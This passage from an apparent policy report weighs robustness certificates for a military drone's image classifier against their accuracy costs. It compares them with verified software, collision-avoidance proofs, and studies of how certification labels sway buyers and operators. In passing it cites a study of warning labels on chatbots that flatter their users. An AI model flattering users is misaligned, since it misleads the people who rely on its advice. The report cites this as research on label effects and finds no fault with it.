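Standard test sets don't reveal the problem because they contain few borderline pictures. The digits in this collection are centred and tidy, so a model can do well by using crude clues, such as the number of bright pixels, which happens to predict an 8. A drone's classifier could do the same if every vehicle in its test set were large and clear. A radius of 1.0 is already enough to hide a faint target, as the example of the vehicle 5 pixels across showed. A program office that asks for a larger radius should therefore put small, faint vehicles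 in the test set and check that the classifier still reports them. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem in these experiments but did not remove it.

### What certification costs in accuracy

The fairest comparison uses the same network trained in different ways. Mao and colleagues did this for input changes in which no number changes by more than a set limit. The table gives the strongest result for each kind of training, in percent, from the version of their paper presented in 2025. "Tested" is accuracy under the attacks they tried, and "proved" is certified accuracy.

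| Pictures and limit | Ordinary training, clean | Trained on attacks, clean | Trained on attacks, tested | Certified training, clean | Certified training, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, about 25 steps | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | 91.3 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 78.8 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 91.3 | 79.0 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 step | 48.0 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 27.7 |

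On digits, certified training barely reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8 steps, it loses 37 points, three times as much as training on attacks. The certified network was also less accurate under the attacks that Mao and colleagues tried, at 36.0%. Its only advantage is a guaranteed minimum of 35.4%. Mao and colleagues also tried to certify the attack-trained networks, but failed on each of the first ten pictures after 1,000 seconds apiece.

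Part of the loss occurs because the training switches off many of these networks' neurons, which keeps the calculated ranges narrow. On CIFAR-10 at the larger limit, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active, although training on attacks did.

The gap widens with more data and computing power. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, reports that the best attack-trained model for CIFAR-10 still labels 74% of pictures correctly under attack. That result, from 2024, uses the usual limit of 8 steps, and the model was trained on 300 million generated pictures. Certified models also benefit from extra data, but each doubling of the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy. An air force with a few thousand labelled pictures of enemy vehicles would have little training data by comparison.

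Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change can provide certificates for Euclidean changes. If moving the input by some distance never moves the list of scores by more than that distance, the certified radius is the winning score's lead divided by √2. A lead of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.28. The calculation needs only one pass through the network and no added noise. Brau and colleagues show why the lead can't be used this way in ordinary networks. For one picture, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with the built-in limit certified a radius of about 0.24.

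The limit makes it hard for a network to separate pictures that lie close together. *LipNeXt* (January 2026) reports the best results of this kind. On CIFAR-10, its largest model labels 92.7% of clean pictures correctly and certifies 81.7% at radius 0.14, but only 55.8% at radius 0.42. On ImageNet, a model trained for radius 0.14 labels 57.0% of clean pictures correctly and certifies 41.2%, while one trained for radius 1.0 labels 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%.

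Smoothing does much better on ImageNet, with 60% to 67% certified at radius 1.0 in the 2022 to 2025 results described above. One likely reason is that it works with any network, including transformers, which many of the strongest image models use. A standard transformer has no fixed limit on how fast its scores can change, and Brau and colleagues know of none certified at comparable radii by the other method.

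Smoothing still lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) started with a transformer that labels 88.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. With smoothing, the best method they compared labeled 70.0% correctly at σ = 1.0 and 48.0% at σ = 2.0. They used only 250 pictures, so the 70.0% could be off by about six points, but the drop from 88.6% is much larger than that. The drone's classifier uses σ = 0.5 and labels 77% of clean pictures correctly. If the same network would label 88.6% correctly without smoothing, the smoothing needed for the certificate adds about 116 mistakes per 1,000 ordinary pictures.

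The loss may be greater for a drone that has to find vehicles as well as name them. *Beyond Classification* (2025) measured how adding noise and then removing it, as the best smoothing methods do, affects results on clean pictures. With a lot of noise, the classification score fell from 94.9 to 80.6. The score for marking out objects in a picture fell further, from 79.3 to 61.3, and the score for finding matching pictures in an archive fell from 84.5 to 62.0. With a little noise, the losses were below one point, but the certified radius is also small.

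Using several certified models would not recover much of the loss. Mao and colleagues compared six on the same 10,000 digits at the larger of two limits, and none of the six could certify 452 of them. If the failures had been independent, all six would have failed on hardly any of the same digits.

### Certificates against patches

Researchers can also certify against attacks an enemy could plausibly carry out, such as fixing a printed panel to a vehicle. MRCert, the masking defence by Zhou and colleagues, uses enough masks that, for every permitted patch, at least one covers it completely. With that mask applied, the attacked picture is identical to the clean one, whatever the attacker printed. MRCert certifies a clean picture if its label stays the same under every combination of three masks. If a patch has changed the label, MRCert searches for a mask under which the label stays the same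 when any three more are added.

The size of the change inside the patch therefore doesn't matter, so MRCert can cover patches that turn black pixels white, a far larger change than any Euclidean certificate covers. The table gives 2026 ImageNet results as percentages and compares MRCert with PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, and VOT-CrossCert, a smoothing defence. The last two columns give the share of clean pictures that would keep both the right label and a certificate after any single patch attack.

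| Defence | Right, clean | Certified, 16-pixel patch | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Certified after any attack, 16 | Certified after any attack, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 15.6 |
| PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | 53.4 | impossible | impossible |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 12.1 |

Masking avoids the ten-point loss of clean accuracy that comes with smoothing, because the network still uses the whole picture when nothing looks wrong. It also greatly improves accuracy under attack. In tests on 500 pictures, an undefended network labeled 14.6% correctly when attacked with a 16-pixel patch and none when attacked with a 32-pixel patch. MRCert labeled 62.4% and 49.0% correctly. PatchCURE did better, at 67.6% and 62.2%, but certified none of the successfully attacked pictures. A buyer might reasonably prefer PatchCURE if they only want correct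 labels, but they need MRCert to know which labels to trust.

A tank 7 metres long that spans the full width of a 224-pixel picture appears at 32 pixels per metre. A 32-pixel certificate then covers one square panel up to a metre across. It doesn't cover two panels, a longer strip, or stripes over the whole hull. A bright panel could also make the camera darken the rest of the frame, which would violate the proof's assumption that nothing outside the square changes. Speed is another limit. MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

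Small targets are a more basic problem. If MRCert certifies "no target" for an empty field, the guarantee holds whatever appears in the square, so the drone would provably miss a real tank less than 32 pixels long. Tramèr and colleagues found the same failure with digits, and a larger permitted patch makes it worse. A patch certificate is useful only for vehicles that fill much more of the picture than the patch does.

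### When the loss outweighs the protection

A certified model does more harm than good when its extra mistakes on ordinary pictures outweigh the mistakes it prevents on pictures attacked within the certified limits. For the smoothed drone, this is likely unless an enemy can regularly alter the video feed, because the 116 extra mistakes per 1,000 pictures occur whether or not anyone attacks. A patch defence that only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures can be worthwhile even if attacks are rare, provided the targets are large enough. In both cases, the program office should compare the certified model with one trained on attacks, which may already prevent many of the same mistakes while adding fewer on ordinary pictures.

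## What narrow proofs have delivered in verified software and collision avoidance

Engineers were proving properties of ordinary software long before anyone certified an image classifier, and others have since searched the verified systems for faults. Supporters of robustness certificates can correctly point out that the proofs in the cases below held, and critics can correctly point out that the systems still had faults. A program office needs to know where those faults were, and whether a robustness certificate is similar enough to a software proof to expect the same results.

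### A compiler with a proof

A compiler translates human-readable code into processor instructions. CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the compiler and its proof total 42,000 lines and took three person-years of work. Programs compiled with CompCert run 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a widely used free compiler, at one common setting.

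In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

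CompCert's mistranslations came from parts that the proof didn't cover. Six bugs were in the front end, which reads the C program and works out what each expression means. One of them made CompCert treat −1 as larger than 0 or 1. Two more arose because the proof's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced impossible instructions, which the next tool in the chain rejected.

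The proof did cover the middle of the compiler, which rearranges code to make it run faster. Csmith mainly tests this part, and Yang and colleagues found bugs there in all the other compilers but none in CompCert, even after six years of processor time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find a mistranslation, partly because the main developer had extended the proof into the front end in response to the bug reports.

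Csmith doesn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the clean result doesn't extend to those. Regehr, a co-author of the study, later wrote in a blog post that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying in agreement when machines crash or messages are lost, and programmers often get these rules wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and tested the servers with duplicated packets, reordered packets and disk errors. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs,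 none of them in a protocol.

| Where the fault was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carried out the same request twice would still have passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proving program crashed, the tool reported that any program had passed |

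Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to survive failures. One of the nine came from a proved function, which ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's results but not the memory it needed. The system with the least unproved code had no bugs of this kind.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from one year of work on four systems without proofs, and 12 of the bugs were in protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems are larger and have many more features and users. But even a protocol proof that prevented all 12 bugs would have left about 98% of those reported.

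In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. The study doesn't provide that comparison, and a program office deciding between certification and another month of red-teaming lacks the same kind of evidence.

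### The helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) had a red team attack formally verified software. The programme's aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The red team first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, lock out the operator and take control.

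The builders then rewrote much of the software. Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the builders proved for the quadcopter.

- Its software is memory safe, which rules out many common attacks that work by making a program read or write memory it shouldn't.
- It ignores any command that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on every valid command that reaches it.

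In the next phase, both aircraft carried a second computer running seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years. seL4 isolated the flight-critical software from a section running Linux and a camera program. The red team again had the source code and six weeks, and this time the builders also gave it full administrator access to the Linux section. The team destroyed the quadcopter's camera program in flight, but it could not break out of the Linux section or disturb the flying on either aircraft.

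The test excluded physical attacks, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), who built the aircraft software and described it in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, also assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. They accepted that nobody can rule out radio jamming. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, and they relied on the seL4 computer to shield it from the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof either.

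Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's own account, credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" and describes the vulnerabilities that remained at the end of the programme. Some came from specifications that didn't match what people wanted. An aircraft could leave the area it was supposed to stay in, and an attacker could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because the software had a poor model of its braking. Others were in communications, much of which DARPA had placed out of scope. The rest came from misuse of the tools. Draper Laboratory warns that non-expert users may think they are getting more guarantees than they are and end up with an insecure system.

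That warning is relevant to false confidence because it comes from people who had watched engineers use formal tools for nearly five years. However, it is a general remark and does not include a count of how many users made the mistake.

Press accounts were much less restrained. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) opened with the Little Bird test. WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code* called key parts of the helicopter's computer system "unhackable with existing technology". Big Think said there was now something hackers can't hack, but in the interview it introduced, Fisher claimed only that such a system is "much harder to hack into". In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher wrote that systems built this way could be "significantly more secure than current norms". Cofer and colleagues claimed provable security against "many classes of cyber-attack".

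Journalists dropped the qualifications, and so did DARPA and one of its contractors, Galois. Galois reposted the WIRED passage on its own site. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* advertises tools that "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" and cites HACMS as the proof of concept, although the programme's own red team reported vulnerabilities in the final vehicles. Fisher and colleagues are more careful in the body of their paper, where they stress that the results apply only if the assumptions hold and that the guarantees may be weaker than needed.

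### Networks that turn aircraft away from each other

ACAS Xu tells an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

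*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that can prove statements about such networks and reports its results on ten properties. One property was that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Six properties held on every network tested. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, but the solver timed out on the other four. It also timed out on an eighth property.

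The remaining two properties were false. One failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged these failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The other failure was a real disagreement with the table, and they planned to fix it by retraining. The solver used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues don't claim its results are completely sound.

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. Whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft move between advisories. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work, and Bak and Tran (2022) addressed it in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed conditions favorable to the system, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advisories and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

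Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings that the networks receive, which left a finite number of cases to check. They worked backwards, one second at a time, from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. If they reached a point where the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart and the system was not yet active, they had found an encounter that the system fails to resolve. The search usually found one in under a minute. They then replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

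In one encounter the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder approaching from behind, but the networks turned it back, so it might have been safer without the system.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounding, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covered aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another covered only an aircraft flying at 200 feet per second with an intruder at 185. They found another failure in the original networks at 964 feet per second.

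These failures are rare. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, about 17 ended in a near collision. The networks were an early prototype, so the failures don't show that any system in service is unsafe. But simulation alone did not find every failure. In 150 million runs at equal altitude, no failure involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

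None of this contradicts the proofs from 2017. A network can command a turn every time an intruder is dead ahead and still leave the aircraft on a collision course. *Reluplex* presented its results as a sign that the technique could verify real networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) repeats that assessment. The assessment is reasonable, but it concerns the technique and does not establish that the collision-avoidance system is safe.

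### Where the faults gathered

Testers found no proved property that was false in the compiler, the distributed systems or the HACMS vehicles. This is good evidence that a machine-checked proof removes the faults it covers, including faults that ordinary testing kept finding in similar software.

In the compiler and the distributed systems, most of the remaining faults were in the code that fed the proved part, in the description of the processor, or in the specification. Testers can therefore concentrate on these parts. The connecting code, specifications and supporting tools that contained the 16 distributed-system bugs typically come to only a few hundred lines, and Fonseca and colleagues built test tools for them that detect 13 of the 16. A program office could do the same for the code around a certified classifier, such as the software that crops and resizes each frame.

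The near collisions in ACAS Xu have a different cause. The researchers had proved useful facts about single decisions, but the aircraft's safety depends on a sequence of them. The problem wasn't a mistake at the edge of the proof, so more careful testing of the surrounding code would not have solved it. The reconnaissance drone has the same problem if it steers towards whatever it labels "tank", since each label then affects which pictures the classifier receives next.

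### How far a certificate resembles a software proof

CompCert's proof applies to every program in the part of C it supports, including programs not yet written, whereas the drone's certificates apply only to small regions around 600 test images. Katz and colleagues produced both kinds of result for ACAS Xu. Of their ten properties, the one about an intruder ahead covers every distance, angle and speed that fits its description. They also tested one network for robustness around five arbitrary inputs. Around three of them, changing each number by up to 0.1 never altered the advice, but around the other two, a change of 0.05 or less was enough to alter it.

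With only five inputs, local results could in principle be combined into a global one. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1. A box that extends 0.1 to either side of a point spans a fifth of each range, so 5⁵ = 3,125 boxes cover every possible input, and a computer could check them all. The drone's picture consists of 150,528 numbers. Covering all possible pictures with boxes of the same width would take 5¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes, a number with more than 100,000 digits.

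Even with unlimited computing power, a classifier that gives more than one answer couldn't have a certificate of radius 1.0 for every possible picture. If it did, someone could turn a picture of a tank into a picture of an empty field in steps shorter than 1.0, and the label would never change. But a software property such as "ignore every command without valid credentials" can hold for all inputs without making the software useless.

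The CompCert and ACAS Xu proofs also had a standard for the right answer, which robustness certificates lack. For CompCert, a correct translation behaves like the original program. For ACAS Xu, the researchers could compare the networks with the table, and so recognised one of the failed properties as a real fault. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a tank, so a robustness certificate requires only that the label stay the same.

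That difference does limited damage, because memory safety doesn't define a right answer either, and a memory-safe autopilot can still fly into a hillside. Memory safety is valuable because it holds for every input and because attackers often exploit memory errors. The drone's certificates don't cover the frames it will receive in flight, and there is little public evidence that attackers often exploit the kind of error the certificates rule out.

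A certificate is more like a software proof when the system certifies each picture as it arrives and the design limits how much an attacker can change. The archive described earlier, which receives every picture by two routes, would work this way if its copies matched closely enough. The guarantee would apply to the picture in use and depend on a limit the archive enforces, much as the security of Little Bird depended on seL4 keeping the camera software away from the flight controls.

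For the drone, HACMS better supports buying a different proof, one that covers the code that checks commands, verifies signatures on video frames and counts the votes of the noisy copies. This code is ordinary software with a clear specification, so a contractor could prove that it meets that specification for every input. The record suggests that such a proof would hold up against a capable red team.

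## How certification labels affect program offices and operators

Draper Laboratory's warning about non-expert users and the security theatre that Cullen and colleagues expect are both predictions about behaviour. If these predictions are right, a program office that has a certificate will cut back on tests that the certificate can't replace, and an operator who hears that a classifier is certified will accept more of its wrong labels.

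No published experiment appears to have shown a robustness certificate to program offices or operators. The nearest evidence on program offices comes from older certification schemes, and the nearest on operators comes from experiments with AI advice. Certification has often become a paperwork exercise, and claims about testing sway military users somewhat. Whether people given a narrow guarantee stop looking for other dangers is still mostly guesswork.

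### The Windows 2000 certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor states its product's security claims, often following a protection profile, which is a standard list of requirements and assumed threats for that type of product. An accredited laboratory checks the product against the claims, and a national body issues the certificate. For many years the main result was an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which showed how thoroughly the laboratory had examined the product. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) explains that a buyer can be more confident that a product performs as advertised if it is rated EAL4 rather than EAL2, but the EAL4 product won't necessarily be more secure.

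The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Information Assurance* (2006) describes the rule that created a market for these certificates. From 1 July 2002, US agencies buying commercial security products for national security systems had to choose products that had passed Common Criteria or an equivalent evaluation. National security systems are those that hold classified information or support intelligence work.

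Three months later, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4. The company promoted the result heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Microsoft had sponsored the evaluation and chosen the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which is meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers "inadvertent or casual attempts" to get past the security. A reader's comment under *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (Schneier, 2005) quotes a further line, which rules out using the profile for systems that need protection against determined attackers. *Data Protection and Security*, university course notes from METU, recommends writing the result as "CAPP/EAL4" so that the profile always appears beside the level.

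Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the best-known critique, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. Shapiro argued that the certificate amounted to advice not to connect the computer to the internet and not to install software from anyone the owner didn't fully trust. Shapiro also thought the profile's reference to a "moderate" level of risk was too generous. In a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), Shapiro called this "grade inflation" and attributed it to a fear that people would see assurance as impossibly difficult. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, thought that Shapiro had the general idea but complained that people often overstate what an EAL implies about security.

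In August 2003, ten months after Microsoft's announcement, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate covered casual misuse by friendly users, so it had not ruled out such an attack.

"EAL4" works much like "certified" in the reconnaissance drone example. Both labels describe how carefully someone checked a claim, but not how much the claim covers, which is set out in the protection profile for EAL4 and the certified radius for the drone. An approving official who hears only the label knows that the check was careful but has to guess what it covered.

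### What the auditors found

GAO found that the evaluations did some good. Officials who ran the US scheme told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said the process had improved how they developed software. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit, and 11 said the list of evaluated products had helped them decide what to buy.

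Other findings are reasons for caution about relying on certificates. Ten of the 18 agencies complained that the listed products weren't the current versions, and retraining creates the same problem for the drone's classifier. When a laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. A contractor could similarly leave out the kinds of images on which certification goes badly.

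The scheme had collected no data on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors, so nobody could say whether evaluated products were safer in use. GAO recommended that the scheme consider collecting this data.

The committee that set the rule warned that being on the list means only that a product met its own claims, not that it is secure, and it encouraged agencies to read those claims before buying. GAO doesn't report how many agencies read the claims, or whether any agency dropped another safeguard because a product was on the list. Those facts would have been the most useful for judging the charge of false confidence.

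People in the industry seem to have understood the limits of certification. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), vendors called the process expensive and cumbersome, and security specialists called it a paperwork drill. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the software company Symantec, said, "We're just going through the motions." Shapiro, by then more forgiving, said the scheme itself was sound.

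They complain that vendors and agencies were wasting money on a certificate that everyone needed and few people valued. If the Defense Department made robustness certificates compulsory, this kind of waste seems more likely among specialists than false confidence. It would still do harm, because the money would come out of a budget that could have paid for red-teaming.

The US scheme later dropped general levels and now accepts a product only if the vendor claims exact conformance to an approved profile for that type of product, such as a firewall or a mobile phone. The profile specifies the tests. In 2006 members of the international agreement recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4, but according to the encyclopedia article *IEC 15408*, they now do so only up to EAL2. The equivalent for robustness certificates would be for the buyer to set the norm, radius and test images for each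 type of system. This should make it harder for a vendor to earn an impressive grade against a mild threat, though it is unclear whether buyers understand the new certificates any better than the old ones.

### A safety case that assumed safety

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, and that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team had accepted it with the support of an independent adviser, QinetiQ.

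When BAE Systems finished its work, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% were "unclassified". The company did not disclose those figures at the meeting where the customer accepted the work. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption turned writing the safety case into form-filling.

The Nimrod case is much better evidence about military buyers than anything from the software market. A project team, a contractor and an independent adviser all passed a safety case that didn't support its conclusion. They already believed the aircraft was safe, so the document didn't persuade them of it, but preparing it was the best opportunity to discover that the aircraft was unsafe, and that opportunity was wasted.

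A certificate could serve the same purpose for the drone. Suppose the project's hazard list has an entry for "adversarial attack", and the program office is already keen to field the drone. A certificate looks respectable enough for someone to mark the entry closed, even if nobody believes anything false about pixel norms. Better explanations of the radius therefore wouldn't prevent this, but a rule that only independent testers can close the entry might.

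### Who asks for a seal

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) examines another way labels can mislead. It compares websites that had privacy seals sold by the company TRUSTe with other sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites.

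Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe checked little before selling them a seal. The pattern didn't appear among sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements.

A valid robustness certificate is much harder to obtain than a TRUSTe seal, so a contractor can't simply buy one. But contractors could still be selective about which results they show. A contractor whose drone does badly against decoys has more reason to put the certificate on the first page than one whose drone does well. A program office can prevent this by asking every bidder for the same results.

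Edelman measured the sites but not their visitors, so the 5.4% doesn't show whether anyone was misled. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence on that question from a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that covered an online shop's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although nobody had checked the products. Critics fear that the word "certified" will lead people to overextend a narrow assurance in the same way.

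### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

The experiments on operators give more direct evidence because they record what people do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised five times and then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

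The researchers varied one sentence about the adviser. Some participants read that it "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while others read that it was "still undergoing testing and being trained". The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of which sentence they had read.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time overall. When the adviser was an AI system, the claim of extensive testing raised the rate by about 1.7 percentage points. This effect was statistically significant but small, and it came mostly from people who already trusted AI, while those with below-median trust reacted little to the claim. The effect also varied with skill. People who had made no mistakes in practice changed their answers about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI system and 16% for one still in testing, while those who had done badly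 in practice changed their answers equally often for both.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were harder to sway but paid much more attention to the sentence about testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had extensive testing behind it and 4.6% when it didn't. In the comparison group the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (A summary table in the same paper gives overall rates about twice as high, so the ratio between the cadets' two figures is safer to rely on than either figure.)

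Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because officers ought to give more weight to a better-tested system. That is fair if the claim about testing is true and relevant. In the experiment, though, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets gained nothing from their extra deference. People who have learned to respect test evidence could be more easily misled by an overstated label than people who ignore such evidence.

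The cadets also did better when the AI system was wrong. They followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. The advice was wrong in about half of those rounds, so when it was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

Senior officers also respond to signs that a system is supervised. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to rate their trust in fictional AI systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, international oversight raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no oversight, and US oversight raised it by almost as much. Moving from moderate to maximum precision had a similar effect, of 0.11. These officers, who belong to the group from which the US military draws its generals and admirals,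 therefore gave about as much weight to regulatory oversight as to precision. However, they were reporting their attitudes to an imaginary war, and regulation differs from certification.

### What happens when the label mentions a proof

Only one of the available experiments used a label about formal proof, and it concerned investing. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand some of it to an automated investment adviser. One group learned nothing about the adviser's quality. A second read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, had certified it. A third read that mathematical methods had formally proved that it worked correctly, which is a much broader guarantee than a robustness certificate provides. A fourth group had a human adviser.

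| What participants knew about the automated adviser | Average investment | Trust, 1 to 5 | Feeling of understanding it, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its quality | €51,673 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Certified by TÜV | €54,454 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Formally proved correct | €56,020 | 3.04 | 3.30 |

The proof had no significant effect on trust or on the sum invested. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people are unduly impressed by mathematics, because with about 130 people in each group, the results are compatible with the proof reducing the average investment by about €3,000 or raising it by about €12,000.

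The last column is more worrying because people who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser significantly better. They had received some extra information, so part of the feeling may have been justified. But if a certificate makes an operator feel they know the drone's limits better without providing any information about decoys or paint, the operator may ask fewer questions about either.

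Other labels have also changed what people say more than what they do. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to their judgements of three scenarios, though people who read "trustworthy" thought the technology more benevolent and easier to use. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, labels warning that a chatbot tends to flatter its users lowered trust slightly but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A survey asking officers what they think of certificates could therefore be a poor guide to how they would use a certified drone.

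Operators may also skip the number on a certificate, such as "radius 1.0", and read only the word "certified". Some of the people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, feared that technical measures would overwhelm or bore a system's end users.

### When people trust too little

Several studies of military users suggest that too little trust is at least as common as too much trust, the danger assumed so far. Where users trust a system too little, an assurance that raised their trust would do some good.

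The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no sign that people deferred to the AI system.

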